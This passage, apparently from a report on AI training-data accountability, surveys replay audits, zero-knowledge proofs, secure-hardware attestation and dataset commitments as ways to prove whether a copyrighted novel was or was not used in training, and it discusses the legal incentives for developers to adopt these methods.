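| Joining the records of two training runs to hide what went into the second | Caught, because the weights jump and the model has no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump | Caught, because the invented checkpoints show no fresh memory of the data |
| Claiming to have used data that the developer left out | Flagged for retraining, even when the omission was small |
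| Adding a lot of undeclared data to one segment | Missed by the memory test, but caught from the movement of the weights and by retraining |
| Adding a little undeclared data to a few segments | Not caught |
| Making very small direct changes to the weights | Not caught |

The novelist's book would usually be a much smaller addition than any in the experiment. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, and the smallest addition tested was 5%, or about 190 novels' worth of text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its confidential data and weights, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training.

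### Replaying training steps

A later paper, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), describes software that makes the record more detailed by logging every training step. For each step, it fingerprints the weights before and after, hashes the data used, and signs the entry. It also replays a random 1% of the steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the method nearly always caught undeclared text in the amounts needed to poison a model, which the statistical test by Choi and colleagues could not do reliably. Training took at most 19% longer.

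However, the signing program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer cannot alter the program or imitate its output. This is a strong assumption, because the developer employs many expert programmers. Liu and Sharma also suggest a cryptographic alternative, but it would be slower.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company has to seal its records before the auditor randomly chooses which training steps to repeat. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of selecting at least one bad step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. Concentrating on steps with unusual statistics cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the cheating was skipped updates that looked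 normal.

Choi and colleagues had to tolerate small differences between the original and repeated training runs, because hardware adds some randomness. A developer could hide small changes within that tolerance. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which removes the need for any tolerance.

These methods work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its training data as it goes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that a developer cannot commit to data that doesn't exist yet. Sealing the data afterwards provides weaker evidence. According to *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), replaying a sealed record of reinforcement learning can show that nobody altered the record, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

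### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that the declared training procedure, run on the committed data, produces the committed weights. The developer would write the calculation as a huge set of equations and prove that it knows numbers that satisfy them all.

Such proofs are quick to check because a random test can expose an error without repeating the calculation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the calculation takes about n³ multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random vector r and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr will almost certainly differ. Practical systems apply more elaborate tests to committed values, so the auditor never sees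 the matrices.

The developer does most of the computing these proofs require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on one processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, 1,000 steps would take almost three days. The systems behind these figures fine-tune a small add-on and leave the original model unchanged, so their proofs do not cover pre-training, where a developer is most likely to have used a novel. Training a whole network is harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needs about 15 minutes per training iteration for an old image-recognition model.

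Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving a model's loss on chosen text rather than its training, although they describe their system as a proof of training. The developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses the text, and the developer proves the loss. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this to get trustworthy membership inference scores from a secret model, although a low loss would still be ambiguous.

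Ordinary proofs of training also reveal the training procedure, because the auditor has to know which calculation to check. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure before pre-training, and the procedure would stay private. Devices on the network cables would record what the computers send one another. The auditor would then pick random parts of the calculation, and the developer would prove only those.

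Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a working version is about three years away. Nobody has built it, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature and would have auditors repeat sampled calculations on isolated computers.

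### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, containing hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. An auditor can check the signature with the manufacturer's help, without seeing the data.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) did this with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. A large dataset does not fit in protected memory, so the program must fetch records from an ordinary disk, in random order. It hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the result into a running product. Because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, the final number identifies the dataset however the program shuffled it. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the operator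 cannot secretly swap records.

They trained GPT-2 from scratch in this way and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. The measurements added at most 5.6% to training time and 2.3% to fine-tuning time, not counting the overhead of running in secure mode. They cover every step and add far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof.

The auditor has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that nobody physically tampers with the hardware or extracts secrets through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Those assumptions suit a customer renting a computer from a reputable cloud company better than an auditor checking a developer that owns the building and can open the machines.

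The experiments used one graphics chip, but developers train leading models on thousands. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's secure mode can now also encrypt the links between chips in one system. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for training across many machines to future work.

### Proving that a book was or was not used

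Inclusion is the easiest claim to prove. The developer needs the 960-byte proof for the novel and one of these methods to link the root to the model. A publisher whose licence pays per title might ask for this proof. However, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that including an item in the training data does not mean it materially influenced the model.

To prove that it did not use the novel, a developer also has to show that it trained on no data outside the commitment. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains first on its own scraped data and then on the declared data. The proof therefore has to cover all training, from random weights through post-training. If the developer built on another company's model, it needs a proof for that model too.

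Spot checks are too weak to reliably detect a single work in the training data. A novel of 130,000 tokens would fill about a quarter of one training step in the GPT-2 experiment. If the developer used it once and the auditor replays 1% of the steps, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it. Secure hardware or a proof of every step would cover the steps that the auditor doesn't replay.

Someone also has to search the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. An auditor can then ask the developer to run a chosen calculation on the data and weights and prove that the result is correct. The calculation could be a search for any 50-word passage from the novel. If the search found none, the auditor would learn only that about the dataset.

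This search would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a detailed plot summary. The auditor could search for similar meaning instead, but would have to set a threshold for similarity. A loose threshold might flag every detective story set in a country house, while a strict one would miss a careful paraphrase.

Synthetic data makes exclusion even harder to prove. If another model was trained on the novel and wrote stories based on it, training on those stories could expose the developer's model to the novel's influence even though the book was never in its dataset. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model was trained on images from a particular generator. But an auditor has to know which generator to suspect, and the test does not reveal what that generator was trained on.

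### Lawful acquisition

These methods cannot prove that a developer acquired a book lawfully. If a developer labels a pirated novel "purchased" and commits to it, the commitment is valid, and a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation would correctly confirm that the developer trained on the mislabelled file. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of novels that other researchers had copied from a self-publishing website without asking the authors. The chip's attestation would have been equally valid if every author had agreed.

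Commitments can at least help verify dates. If a developer commits to its invoices together with the files, it cannot add a backdated invoice later. This would have been useful in a case like *Bartz*, where the purchase dates mattered.

Suppliers could also sign what they sell. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) showed that, in a standard theoretical model, zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all calculations that depend on outside information, such as a human judgement or the result of an experiment, but that they can if the outside source signs its answers. Who sold a file is also outside information, so a supplier's signature might allow a proof to cover it.

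A publisher could sign the Merkle root of each delivery, together with the buyer's name, the date and the permitted uses. The developer could then prove that every file in the licensed part of its dataset was covered by a recognised publisher's signature, without revealing the publisher. This would largely answer xAI's objection that naming its sources would help competitors. The signature would have to cover the buyer's name, because otherwise a pirated copy of the same files would pass the check.

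*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system that ties a model to a dataset signed by an authority such as a hospital. The system is fast because it does not prove the individual training steps, but undeclared data could enter during those steps.

The signer may be lying, as with any signed provenance record. Much training data also has no one to sign for it. Most web pages carry no signature, and a developer relying on a copyright exception may never have dealt with the rightsholder.

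### What would make developers use these methods

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers typically made general claims about their data that nobody could verify, instead of using the tools available. Neither the EU template nor California's AB 2013 requires developers to provide a cryptographic commitment to their data.

A developer could hash a trillion tokens of text on one server within hours, so cost does not explain the lack of commitments. Proving what a model was trained on would cost more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate $2–10 million for a $100 million training run, mostly because hardware runs more slowly when its results must be exactly repeatable. That is far less than Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, but such a proof would not have helped Anthropic deny that it had downloaded pirated books.

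A developer benefits from proving what it trained a model on only if the truth is in its favour. A cryptographic commitment to the training data can also become evidence against the developer, which could no longer substitute a cleaner dataset if a court ordered an inspection. Developers that are unsure where their data came from therefore have a good reason not to make such a commitment.

The law could give developers more reason to commit to their training data. Under the French bill, a developer would have to rebut the presumption that it had used a work, and a commitment made before the dispute would make its inventory much more credible. Lawmakers could also require developers to give a regulator the root of each training dataset before training begins. A root reveals no trade secrets, and a regulator that later obtained the dataset could check that it was the one the developer had committed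 to. Proving that the model was trained on that dataset would still require one of the more demanding methods.
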